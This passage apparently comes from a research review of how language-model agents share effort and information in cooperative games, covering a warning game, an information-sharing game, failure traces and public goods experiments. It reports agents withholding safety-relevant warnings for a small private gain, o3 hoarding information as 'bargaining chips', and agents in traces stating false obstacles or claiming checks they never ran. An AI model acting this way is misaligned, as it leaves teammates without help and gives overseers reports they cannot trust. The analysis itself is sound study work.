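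Muse and Fable queried more than half the time in every combination, so neither has a boundary to estimate. Muse's query rate was still 23.1 percentage points higher when it received all of the team reward than when it received none. For Fable the difference was only 4.7 points, because it queried about 95% of the time even when it received none.

### Understanding an incentive and acting on it

All five models could identify which action paid more, so arithmetic mistakes cannot explain the gap between Sol's 0.0% and Fable's 97.9% below the boundary. Testing whether a model knows the private cost of helping predicts very little about whether that cost will determine its choice.

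Close tracking of the boundary is good evidence that a model follows its private incentives, but below the boundary, following them means withholding help. Sol and Nemotron each made 1,395 decisions below the boundary and never queried. Every time, the scripted partner went on to make an unsafe choice that a query would have prevented. An operator who controls the shares can get such a model to query by slightly increasing its share. An operator who cannot change the shares would get more help from Fable, even though Fable has no measurable boundary.

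Work on older models suggested that stronger reasoning makes models more self-interested in this way. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, found that GPT-4o cooperated more than a payoff-maximising agent would and responded little to incentives. o3-mini, which works through a problem at length before answering, maximised its payoff more consistently. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games. Fable and Opus do not easily fit a simple version of that account, because both worked out the private payoffs perfectly and still often helped at a loss.

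Malenfant also asked each model to write a one-line rationale with its decision. Just below the boundary, Sol and Nemotron compared payoffs of 0.50 for the local action and 0.45 for the query, and chose the local action. Fable made the same comparison but refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Muse queried in 271 of 405 decisions at that point, often citing a "public safety duty", and worked locally in the other 134. Opus mostly followed the payoffs but queried in 60 of 405 decisions, usually after working out that doing so would lower its own payoff.

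These lines may not show what caused each model's choice, because a model can write a fitting justification for an action it would have taken anyway. The prompt also asked for a payoff check and a "safety-or-format check", so it supplied much of the vocabulary the models used to explain themselves. Malenfant therefore claims only that the rationales are consistent with the behaviour. A stronger test would keep the payoffs fixed, describe the unsafe option in neutral terms, and see whether Fable still queried.

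### Equal payoffs, different behaviour

Both of Malenfant's experiments include a setting in which each agent's private share is one half and the query cost is 0.20. The boundary at that cost is 0.55, so an agent whose partner queries loses 0.05 by querying too. In the ordinary two-agent game, Sol queried in 77.8% of decisions at this cost and Fable in 1.1%. With a scripted partner and the same payoffs, Sol never queried, while Fable queried almost every time.

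The two models swapped behaviors between prompts, even though the payoffs stayed the same. The results therefore don't support a general rule that Sol follows its private payoff or that Fable puts the other agent's safety first.

The most likely explanation for Sol's behaviour is the objective it received. The scripted experiment made private payoff the stated objective, so choosing the local action also followed the instructions. In the whole game, the original rules seem to have included the goal of helping the group avoid unsafe final choices instead, since several of the prompts that Malenfant later obtained by automatic optimisation repeat that goal. Sol may have pursued whichever objective the prompt set. If so, its precise boundary is stronger evidence of how well it follows an instruction to maximise a stated payoff than of whether it would withhold effort without one.

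Fable moved against both instructions, so obedience cannot explain its reversal, but how certain it was of the consequences might. With a scripted partner, the prompt stated the consequence of each action, and a local action led to a known unsafe choice by another agent. In the whole game, a query might be wasted, because the partner might not query and might not use the warning. Fable's sensitivity to larger team rewards fits this explanation, as does its near-total switch to local work once a self-interested agent would need complete confidence in its partner. The request for a safety check may also have drawn its attention to the harm. Its trouble with the protocol is a weaker explanation, since its first actions were nearly always readable in both experiments.

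Details of procedure also affect contributions in public goods games. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) simulated such games with Mistral, Qwen and Llama models and varied the private return, which is the amount a contributor gets back for each unit contributed. Asking the agents for their expectations raised average contributions by 0.98, 1.06 and 1.22 units at private returns of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. A joint test found no evidence that the effects of the experimental conditions depended on the private return. This test does not show whether the agents contributed more when the private return was higher.

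The private-share experiment is also limited because it states the payoffs explicitly, whereas an agent outside a game rarely knows its share. The test-writing agent in the database example would have to guess how likely the plan is to contain a fault, how much damage the fault would do, whether its colleague would heed a warning, and how much any of this would count in its own evaluation. An agent that follows a stated incentive to within 0.05 might miss an unstated one, or infer one that its operator never intended. The scripted partner also removes the mistrust that seems to have affected Opus in large teams and perhaps Fable in small ones. To find out which of these differences reversed the models' behaviour, an experimenter would have to introduce them one at a time, for example by telling an agent in the whole game that its partner is certain to query.

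## When helping costs nothing: unwillingness or inability

In Malenfant's game, an agent gave up its local reward by making a query, even when the query itself was free. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that loss too in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. In their game, an agent can send a colleague information without losing points, time or the information itself. They conclude that several capable models still deliberately hold back. Their data support this fairly well for OpenAI's o3 and poorly for the smaller o3-mini.

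### The game and its ceiling

Ten copies of one model play for 20 rounds. At the start, each holds its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces chosen at random from the 100, so other agents hold most of what it needs. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit any task for which it holds all four, with no limit on the number of actions. A public directory shows who holds what. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits and then receives a new one. Every agent is prompted to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate.

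An agent's own payoff is $10,000 times the number of tasks it submits. Sending a piece to another agent does not change this payoff, and the sender keeps a copy. Sending a false value halves the recipient's revenue from the task but does not affect the sender's. The cost of helping and the helper's private share are therefore both zero, so there is no incentive gap. An agent that cares only about its own revenue is indifferent between sending and withholding, but one that follows the instruction or gives any weight to the others' revenue will send.

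This indifference holds for a single transfer. Over 20 rounds, an agent might hope to get more from the others by making them trade for its information. Bargaining gains nothing if the others follow the instruction, because they would send their pieces anyway, but an agent that doubts they will may still withhold its information to bargain with.

Yadav and colleagues compare each model with a hand-written program that asks for every missing piece, answers every request and submits every task as soon as it can. An agent asks for pieces in one round, the holders reply on their own turns, and the agent submits in the next round, so a task takes two rounds. Over 20 rounds, ten agents with two tasks each at a time should then finish about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks. The program averaged 204 because pieces spread during the game, so agents increasingly had what they needed without asking.

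This ceiling is demanding, but the published rules seem to allow a higher total. Since sending is free and unlimited, every agent could send all its pieces to all the others in the first round without waiting for requests. Each agent would then hold all 100 pieces and could submit two tasks in each of the remaining 19 rounds, for a total of 380 tasks across all agents.

### Automating requests or replies

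The experiment tested eight models, with five runs for each. All eight date from 2025 and have since been superseded. The table shows their output as a percentage of the ceiling in normal play and in two variants of the game.

| Model | Normal play | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
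| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

In normal play, o3 finished only a third as many tasks as o3-mini, although it is the more capable model. Across all eight models, output had almost no correlation with general ability as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes (r = 0.16). With only eight models, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strong in either direction.

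The two variants are meant to separate unwillingness from inability. With automatic requests, the system asks for every missing piece on each agent's behalf in every round, so the agents only have to reply and submit. A model that will not share should do badly in this variant. With automatic replies, the system answers every request truthfully, so the agents only have to ask and submit, and a model should do badly if it cannot play the game.

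Gemini 2.5 Flash is a clear case of inability. It reached 86.4% of the ceiling when the system asked for information on its behalf, but only 25.6% when it had to ask for itself. The pattern is reversed for o3, which can evidently ask and submit, since it came close to the ceiling with automatic replies. But its teams did badly whenever they depended on other copies of o3 to send information. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in all three conditions.

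### Did the models withhold on purpose?

In normal play, o3-mini answered 94.6% of requests and finished almost three times as many tasks as it did under automatic requests. A settled unwillingness to share would have reduced its output in normal play too, so the automatic requests must have changed how it behaved. Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall under automatic requests to agents that withhold, delay or falsify information, and the lay summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes many of the models as refusing to help. On this reading, o3-mini is among the least cooperative models in the study.

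One possible cause is the number of requests. At the start, an agent lacks about seven of the eight pieces its two tasks need, so the system sends about seven requests per agent in the first round and repeats any that go unanswered. In normal play, o3-mini's agents averaged only about two messages per turn, including both requests and replies, although one message can cover several pieces. The study's appendix reports what else changed, using "ready task" to mean one for which the agent holds all four pieces.

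| Model | Requests answered, normal play (%) | Requests answered, automatic requests (%) | Ready tasks submitted, normal play (%) | Ready tasks submitted, automatic requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.6 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 60.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4 | 65.0 | 95.1 | 70.5 |
| o3 | 60.1 | 61.7 | 44.6 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108.1 | 95.9 | 99.8 | 96.2 |

GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests when they were automatic, yet its output fell by half, so output in this variant cannot be a simple measure of willingness to share. o3-mini answered fewer requests, but the drop was too small to explain how far its output fell. If each request had a 76.5% chance of an answer and the system repeated the unanswered ones, a task with four missing pieces would take about three rounds instead of two. Output would be around two thirds of the ceiling, far above the 17.2% that o3-mini reached.

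Some of the loss apparently came at submission, which the agents still handled themselves. An agent that doesn't submit its own finished task forgoes $10,000 and keeps no information from others by doing so, so this looks more like losing track of its work under a heavier load.

Neither measure is very reliable, though. Each agent has only two tasks at a time, so a team can have at most 20 ready tasks left over at the end of a game. The reported rate for o3 in normal play would imply more than 40, so the measure must count something other than distinct tasks, perhaps rejected submissions or the same waiting task in several rounds. Rejected submissions could also become more common when colleagues fail to reply.

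The share of requests answered includes transfers that nobody asked for, which is why Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded 100%. In a version of the game with 20 agents, even the program that answers every request scored 85%. For the same 20-round game, another table in the appendix lists o3-mini at 70.5% instead of 94.6%, and GPT-4.1-mini at 15.8% instead of 77.0%.

The appendix therefore supports the explanation that o3-mini was overloaded, but does not prove it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did better with automatic requests than in normal play, so some models could manage the load. An experimenter could test the overload explanation by delivering the same requests a few at a time. If o3-mini's output recovered, unwillingness would not be the main cause.

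### What the agents wrote

Each turn, an agent also fills in a "private thoughts" field that the other agents cannot see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these entries for phrases that suggest deliberate withholding, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first. They excluded phrases such as "wait for" from the strict count because an agent may just be waiting for a reply.

By the strict count, such language appeared in 39.3% of o3's entries, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 2.7% of DeepSeek-R1's. None of the other five models exceeded 0.3%. o3 described one piece as "a great bargaining chip". It used market terms such as "leverage" and "trade" about 27 times per 1,000 words, compared with about once for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

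Together with o3's near-perfect play under automatic replies, these entries are the best evidence of deliberate withholding in the study. For o3-mini, the same analysis is evidence against deliberate withholding. Only 0.1% of its entries matched, and they seem to come from runs in which it did poorly, averaging 27.2 tasks, compared with 102.8 in the main results. The study still presents the entries as confirmation that the models it classes as uncooperative, including o3-mini, chose to withhold.

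A keyword search also counts an agent that uses the word while deciding against withholding. The answer format in the prompt puts the list of actions before the explanation, so an agent that follows it writes the entry after its actions. That makes the entry closer to a justification than to reasoning that comes before the choice of action, which is how Yadav and colleagues describe it. Agents also see their own earlier entries, so one remark about leverage can lead to many more.

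Some of o3's entries, such as "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need," suggest that it may not have realized that agents keep every piece they send. The published prompt tells agents to "transfer" information and doesn't mention that the sender keeps a copy, although an attentive agent could notice that the pieces it has sent are still on its list. If o3 thought that it would lose the pieces it sent, bargaining was a reasonable response to that mistaken belief. Adding one sentence to the prompt saying that senders keep a copy would test this.

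### Instructions, bonuses and hidden scores

The study tested three remedies. The first replaced the general goal with explicit instructions to ask for what you need, send what others ask for, and submit as soon as you can. The second paid the sender $1,000, or 10% of a task's value, for each piece shared. The third hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the agent's own past thoughts. The table gives the average number of tasks completed.

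| Model | Normal play | Explicit steps | Sharing bonus | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
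| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

The bonus raised o3's output by 190.7%, to about half the ceiling, which fits the view that o3 had been holding back because it gained nothing by sending. With the bonus, even an agent that cared only about its own revenue should have sent everything it could, yet o3's measured response rate rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%. The bonus may also have worked partly as a hint that sharing was important. The explicit steps, which came with no payment, still raised o3's output by 82.6%.

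Yadav and colleagues argue that explicit steps help models that lack competence and the bonus helps those that lack willingness. The results for o3 fit this account, but GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which they also class as uncooperative, both gained more from the explicit steps than from the bonus. Those two models may have been willing enough to cooperate once they were told exactly what cooperation required.

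Hiding information had mixed effects. GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its output, though only from about 12 tasks to 25, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed fewer tasks. That drop is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap. This remedy removed three things at once, so the gains do not show that seeing other agents' revenues had made the models competitive.

For someone running a team of agents, the explicit steps look like the best first thing to try, because they raised average output for every model and required no change to the payoffs. Even with them, most models still fell well short of the maximum.

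### Traces from multi-agent systems

In more realistic systems, researchers look for withheld help by reading traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote and did. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems into 14 types. Withheld information accounted for only 0.85%, missing or incomplete verification for 8.2%, and incorrect verification, in which an agent checked something but got it wrong, for 9.1%. These are apparently shares of the labelled failures, not of the traces, since the percentages for all 14 types add up to 100. They also vary between revisions of the work, according to *Maat* (2026), which proposes automatic checks on what agents hand to each other.

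An annotator can label information as withheld only if the trace shows that an agent had it, so the low figure for withheld information doesn't show that agents rarely withhold effort. The test-writing agent that never opened the database plan had no information to withhold. An annotator would label its omission as missing verification at most, and only if they thought that checking the plan was part of the agent's job.

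Even a visible case is weak evidence of motive. In one trace, a phone agent did not tell its supervisor agent what form of username a login required. The supervisor did not ask, and the login failed. The phone agent may have decided not to mention the requirement, failed to see that it mattered, or lost track of it. Cemri and colleagues point out that the same surface behaviour can have different root causes. Malenfant could locate failures more precisely in his warning game because he knew which agent held which fact at each stage.

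*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) later used the same labels with three small open models and found withheld information much more often, in 18.5% and 18.7% of conversations in the two conditions it compares. These are shares of conversations, not of failures, and a conversation can receive several labels, so they do not contradict the 0.85%. The label is a judgement about a whole conversation, not a count of the private facts the agents shared.

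Judgements of this kind can also vary with the judge. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tools for testing multi-agent systems, gave several language models the same outputs and correct answers and found that they could disagree about why a system had failed. Judges would presumably disagree even more about an agent's motive.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had its own files, tools and instructions. They found no run in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. One lead agent accepted text that another agent had quoted from websites and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of them. Agents' claims were checked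 only when the system enforced it, for example by comparing two results automatically.

The agents may simply lack the habit of checking, whoever benefits. A small private share is not a good explanation for their failure to check, because they also failed to check in negotiations and purchases, where checking the other side's claim would have protected their own clients. In one case, a shopping agent noticed that a merchant's story about restocking contradicted a warehouse list that showed units available, but abandoned the purchase anyway. Shekkizhar and colleagues give no failure rates, and they acknowledge that they may have missed some failures because they relied on automatic tagging for much of the analysis.

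Their traces also contain cases that look like withholding but have another cause. An agent with a disabled browser tool reported that it had no web access, although it could have fetched pages from the command line. Another agent listed an expert report as "not provided" when a colleague it had never contacted had it. An outsider could not tell that statement from a lie without logs of what each agent had done. Withholding can also be the right behaviour, as when a negotiator keeps its client's price limit private.

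No field study appears to isolate withheld effort. *TeamGym* (2026) comes closer than ordinary traces because it tests the same problems under three conditions: one model receives all the important facts, several agents each receive some of them, or the agents have to find their facts in longer documents. The difference between the first two conditions measures what a team loses in communication, and the difference between the last two measures what it loses when agents have to search. A loss in the search condition could still mean that the agents searched carelessly or that they could not recognise the facts. To tell these apart, an experimenter would also have to change who benefits from the search while keeping the documents the same, as Malenfant did when he varied the private share.

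## What changes when contributions can be seen

In theory, hidden effort is a problem because nobody can reward or penalise what they cannot observe. An experimenter can test whether this matters for language-model agents by running the same task twice and changing only what the agents see of each other's contributions. Malenfant did something close to this by putting names on the warnings in his game.

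### Named and anonymous warnings

Normally, an agent that uncovers a hazard posts an unsigned note on a board that every agent can read. For this comparison, Malenfant added the posting agent's name to the notes in half the episodes. Thirteen unadapted models with publicly available weights, from Qwen3-0.6B to OLMo3.1-32B, played the two-agent game. Each played 45 episodes with anonymous notes and 45 matching episodes with named ones, in three repeats of 15. None of the five models from the cost and private-share experiments took part.

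Names barely changed how often agents looked for hazards. Averaged over the 13 models, the query rate was 0.17 percentage points lower with named notes. Information transfer, in which a fact found by one agent correctly reaches the agent who needs it, was lower by 1.71 points and team success by 2.56, but these differences could be due to chance. After correction for testing three measures, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if names had no effect) was 0.19 for both.

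Ten of the models never achieved team success with either kind of note, so names could not have lowered their success rate. The table gives the percentage of team success for the other three.

| Model | Anonymous notes | Named notes | Change (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3.1-32B | 28.9 | 6.7 | −22.2 | −35.6 to −11.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.9 | 13.3 | −15.6 | −33.3 to 0.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.0 | 4.4 | +4.4 | 0.0 to 13.3 |

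OLMo's teams succeeded in 13 of 45 episodes with anonymous notes and 3 of 45 with named ones. The interval for the difference excludes zero, but with only three repeats, a stricter test that treats each repeat as one observation cannot produce a p-value below 0.25, even if all three agree. The experiment was too small to establish an effect for any single model.

Malenfant also tested all the models together on six measures, adding local reward, unsafe choices and valid output to the three above. This test squares the changes so increases and decreases don't cancel out. Its p-value is below 0.0001 if all repeats of all models are independent. If the repeats may share influences across models, the p-value is 0.25, which is again the lowest possible value under that assumption.

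The first figure probably overstates the evidence. Four models each showed identical changes across all three repeats on all six measures. For example, Qwen3-0.6B's unsafe choices fell by 20 points each time. Independent samples would rarely agree so closely, so these repeats may be the same evidence counted three times.

The results don't show that names are harmless either. Malenfant could rule out a difference of 5 points or more in only ten of the 78 combinations of model and measure, and in none after correcting for the number of tests.

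In a follow-up analysis of the three models in the table, the average query rate was nearly the same with anonymous notes (43.7%) as with named ones (42.6%). Information transfer, however, fell from 38.1% to 31.5%, and team success from 19.3% to 8.1%. This suggests that any harm from naming arose mostly after the query, when agents had to write, read or act on the warnings. A small model might mistake the added name for part of the warning, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation. The analysis is exploratory because Malenfant selected the three models using the same data.

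He then repeated the comparison on three small models after further training. One method trained them to imitate scripted play, another used reinforcement learning to reward the correct action, and a third used both in turn. Each cell shows the team success rate in percent, first with anonymous notes and then with named ones.

| Model | No further training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Both |
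|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.0 → 4.4 | 75.6 → 57.8 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 64.4 → 66.7 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.0 → 0.0 | 42.2 → 35.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 40.0 → 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.9 → 13.3 | 0.0 → 6.7 | 15.6 → 20.0 | 11.1 → 6.7 |

Training changed the effect of names, but not in a consistent direction. OLMo-7B never succeeded without imitation training, so names seemed to have no effect on it. After that training, it did worse with named notes. Names hurt Qwen's performance before training and helped after either method alone, but it then succeeded less often overall than before training. SmolLM3's small gain from names after both methods is uncertain because the difference varied widely between its three training runs.

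### What a name reveals

Naming who wrote a note was unlikely to change how often agents queried. The name appears only after the agents have decided whether to query, and the episode ends soon afterwards with their final choices. The payoffs don't depend on who wrote a note, and no agent can later thank or punish its partner. An agent that cares only about its payoff should therefore treat named and anonymous notes alike.

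In the two-agent game, recipients could easily tell who wrote even the anonymous notes, because only an agent's partner could uncover the hazard in that agent's case. Adding a name to a correct warning therefore gave the recipient almost no new information.

A name also identifies an agent only if that agent reported something. If no warning arrives, the recipient cannot tell whether its partner chose the local reward or made the query but failed to post a usable note. To make effort visible, the game would have to publish each agent's first choice, for example in a log of who queried, and let the others respond. Malenfant's comparison is better evidence about how small models handle signed messages than about whether observability affects effort.

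### Free-riding in plain view

*Corrupted by Reasoning* describes a game in which agents see contributions directly and can respond to them. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of two groups and decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that group's pot. The pot grows by 60%, and the group's members share it equally.

The groups differ in whether members can impose sanctions. In the sanctioning group, each member sees what the others contributed and can then spend up to 20 extra tokens to reward or punish them. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes away three. Members of the other group keep their extra tokens.

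Every agent sees both groups' contributions, sanctions and payoffs from the previous five rounds. The system reshuffles the agents' labels every round, so no agent can follow a particular free-rider or build a reputation. But a member of the sanctioning group can still punish a low contribution in the same round.

Mild punishment would make free-riding unprofitable. If all seven agents join the sanctioning group, each token contributed returns about 0.23 tokens to the contributor. An agent that keeps all 20 tokens therefore gains about 15.4, but it loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token to punish it. However, the punisher spends its own tokens on a deterrent that benefits the whole group, so each agent has a reason to leave punishment to someone else.

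The table gives results for nine model settings. Free-riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Each figure is the average of five runs, except for o1-preview and o3-mini at high reasoning effort, which had one run each.

| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group (%) | Free-riding (%) | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 46.8 |
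| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9 | 0.0 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5 | 0.0 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 39.8 |

*Corrupted by Reasoning* groups the models into four patterns. The first four models in the table, which answer without a long reasoning stage, became more cooperative as the game went on. o1-mini's contributions gradually fell to zero. o3-mini at low and medium effort kept contributing about 10 tokens whatever happened, while o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. The contrast between Llama and o1-mini largely held under different game parameters and with a prompt written as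 a story.

Sanctions did not guarantee a good result. The contributions of o3-mini at high effort should have produced about 47.5 tokens per agent per round, but the agents ended up with 37.0, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Punishment accounts for the loss, because each token spent on it destroys four in total, while rewards only move tokens between agents. The game follows the design of an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in which people used punishment more than rewards. Every model in the table that used sanctions used rewards more than punishment.

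o1-mini's free-riding shows that agents can withhold contributions even when everyone can see what they do. Hidden effort is therefore not necessary for cooperation to fail. But this doesn't show that visibility is useless. In 72% of its choices, o1-mini joined the group without sanctions, where members could see a free-rider but do nothing to it directly. One of its explanations for contributing nothing was that the group had "no mechanism to enforce or encourage cooperation".

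The game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* cannot show how much the sanctions helped, because the agents chose their own groups. A cooperative model may join the sanctioning group and might have contributed just as much without it. The game also has no condition in which contributions are hidden. Fehr and Gächter separated the effects of visibility and punishment better in their experiments with people, because they assigned the rules. They found that visibility without punishment did not raise contributions.

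The poor results of the reasoning models are also hard to generalise because they come from three OpenAI models tested in early 2025, which differ from the others in more than their use of reasoning. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, made a closer comparison by prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step or reflect before it contributed in a single-round game. They concluded that reasoning can trap a model in choices that make sense for it individually but hurt the group. The contrast may have faded since, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoopEval* that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas with or without reasoning. In a single round, others also have no chance to respond to what they see.

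### Promises and past behaviour

An agent that sees a contribution of 8 tokens learns more from it if it also knows how much the contributor had promised. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* (2026) studies a project in which a group must contribute up front before anyone earns a return, much like building a shared tool that is useless until it is finished. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents tended to free-ride and became stuck in the early stage, while groups of Llama3-8B agents reached the profitable stage.

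When the agents could communicate, precise numeric commitments made cooperation substantially higher and more stable, while vague, slogan-like messages brought only limited improvement. Other agents can check "I will contribute 8 tokens" against what the agent then does, but almost any contribution is consistent with "let us all do our part".

Numeric promises may also help agents coordinate, apart from making contributions easier to check. When a project produces benefits only after enough agents have contributed, each agent needs to know whether the others will contribute enough, and it can add up their promises to estimate this. An experiment could test this explanation by hiding the actual contributions. If the promises still worked, coordination would be the more likely reason. *The Curse of Rationality* also reports that outside incentives can fail during the early stage, when resources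 are scarce, and that mixed groups escaped the deadlock more easily than groups of identical agents.

Seeing more of each other's past behaviour can also make agents cooperate less. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games over 500 rounds and varied how much of the history they could see. A longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Across 378,000 written reasoning traces, the decline was associated with less attention to the future, not with growing suspicion of the other players. An operator who shows agents the full history may therefore get less cooperation than one who shows them only recent rounds.

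### Moral framing

In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) kept actions visible and varied the descriptions of them. Nine models played a prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game, each in one neutral version and three moral ones. In the first moral version, business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings honestly. In the second, rival developers of language models could gain an advantage by violating users' privacy, or avoid paying into a fund to protect it. In the third, rival companies could save money by making a household cleaner that harmed the environment.

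After every round, each player learned what the other had done. But in the main experiments, the partner was a script that either always cooperated or always defected, so being seen had no consequences for the model, and it always earned more by defecting.

A model's score is the percentage of rounds in which it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, or the average percentage of its money that it contributed in the public goods game. The scores below are averages across both games, both partners, and versions with and without a risk of elimination for low earnings.

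| Model | Neutral version | Moral versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

Every model cooperated more in the moral versions, with gains from 7.9 points for Qwen3 to 48.0 for GPT-4o. Both players' actions were visible in all versions, so visibility cannot explain the increase. Even with the moral description, no model cooperated consistently, and all of them cooperated less when low earnings could eliminate them. The gains probably don't come from minor differences in phrasing, because rewording the prompts without changing their meaning changed the cooperation score by only 1.8 points on average in the cases Backmann and colleagues checked.

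Most models cooperated most in the contract version and least in the privacy version. This is surprising if harm to outsiders influenced their choices, because breaking the contract hurts only the other player, while violating privacy hurts users who have no say in the game. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players may matter more, since the contract version makes them partners and the other two make them competitors.

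Moral descriptions had a large effect on these older models, which also makes it more plausible that the safety language in Malenfant's game helped make Fable willing to query at a loss.

Some models also adjusted to their partners' behavior. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated less with a partner that always defected, in both the public goods game and the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek-R1 made a similar adjustment in the public goods game but defected against every kind of partner in the prisoner's dilemma. Making contributions visible can therefore reduce cooperation, because an agent that sees its partner contribute nothing may stop contributing too.

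## Contracts, audits and prosocial agents

Making a contribution visible changes little unless someone can respond to it. An operator can build that response into the rules so that even an agent pursuing only its own score does better by helping. The alternative is to build agents that help even when the rules don't reward it. Researchers have tried both with language models, though mostly in games where every action eventually becomes visible.

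### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues compared four mechanisms for sustaining cooperation. They told six models (counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two) to maximise their own points in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the return. In the traveler's dilemma, players name prices and gain by slightly undercutting each other.

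Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and see the last three rounds. Under reputation, players change partners every round but see each new partner's record. Under mediation, a player can hand its decision to a third party, which follows a published plan that depends on who else has delegated. Under contracts, players agree on payments to one another that depend on what each player does. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

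In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The second column of scores comes from a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Score, equal mix of models | Score after selection | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 | Nothing |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | The partner's past actions |
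| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not available | The partner's past actions with others |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.23 | not available | Also the records of those others |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | Who delegated |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | The current actions |

All four mechanisms can in theory sustain full cooperation among self-interested players, so the large differences in their results come from how the models used them. Reputation did worst. Models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet, and less still when the record was fuller. Contracts did best because one well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did.

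Such a contract can be very simple. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If the contract makes a lone defector transfer 2 to its partner, the defector ends up with 1, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. The partner ends up with 2, more than the 1 it would get by also defecting.

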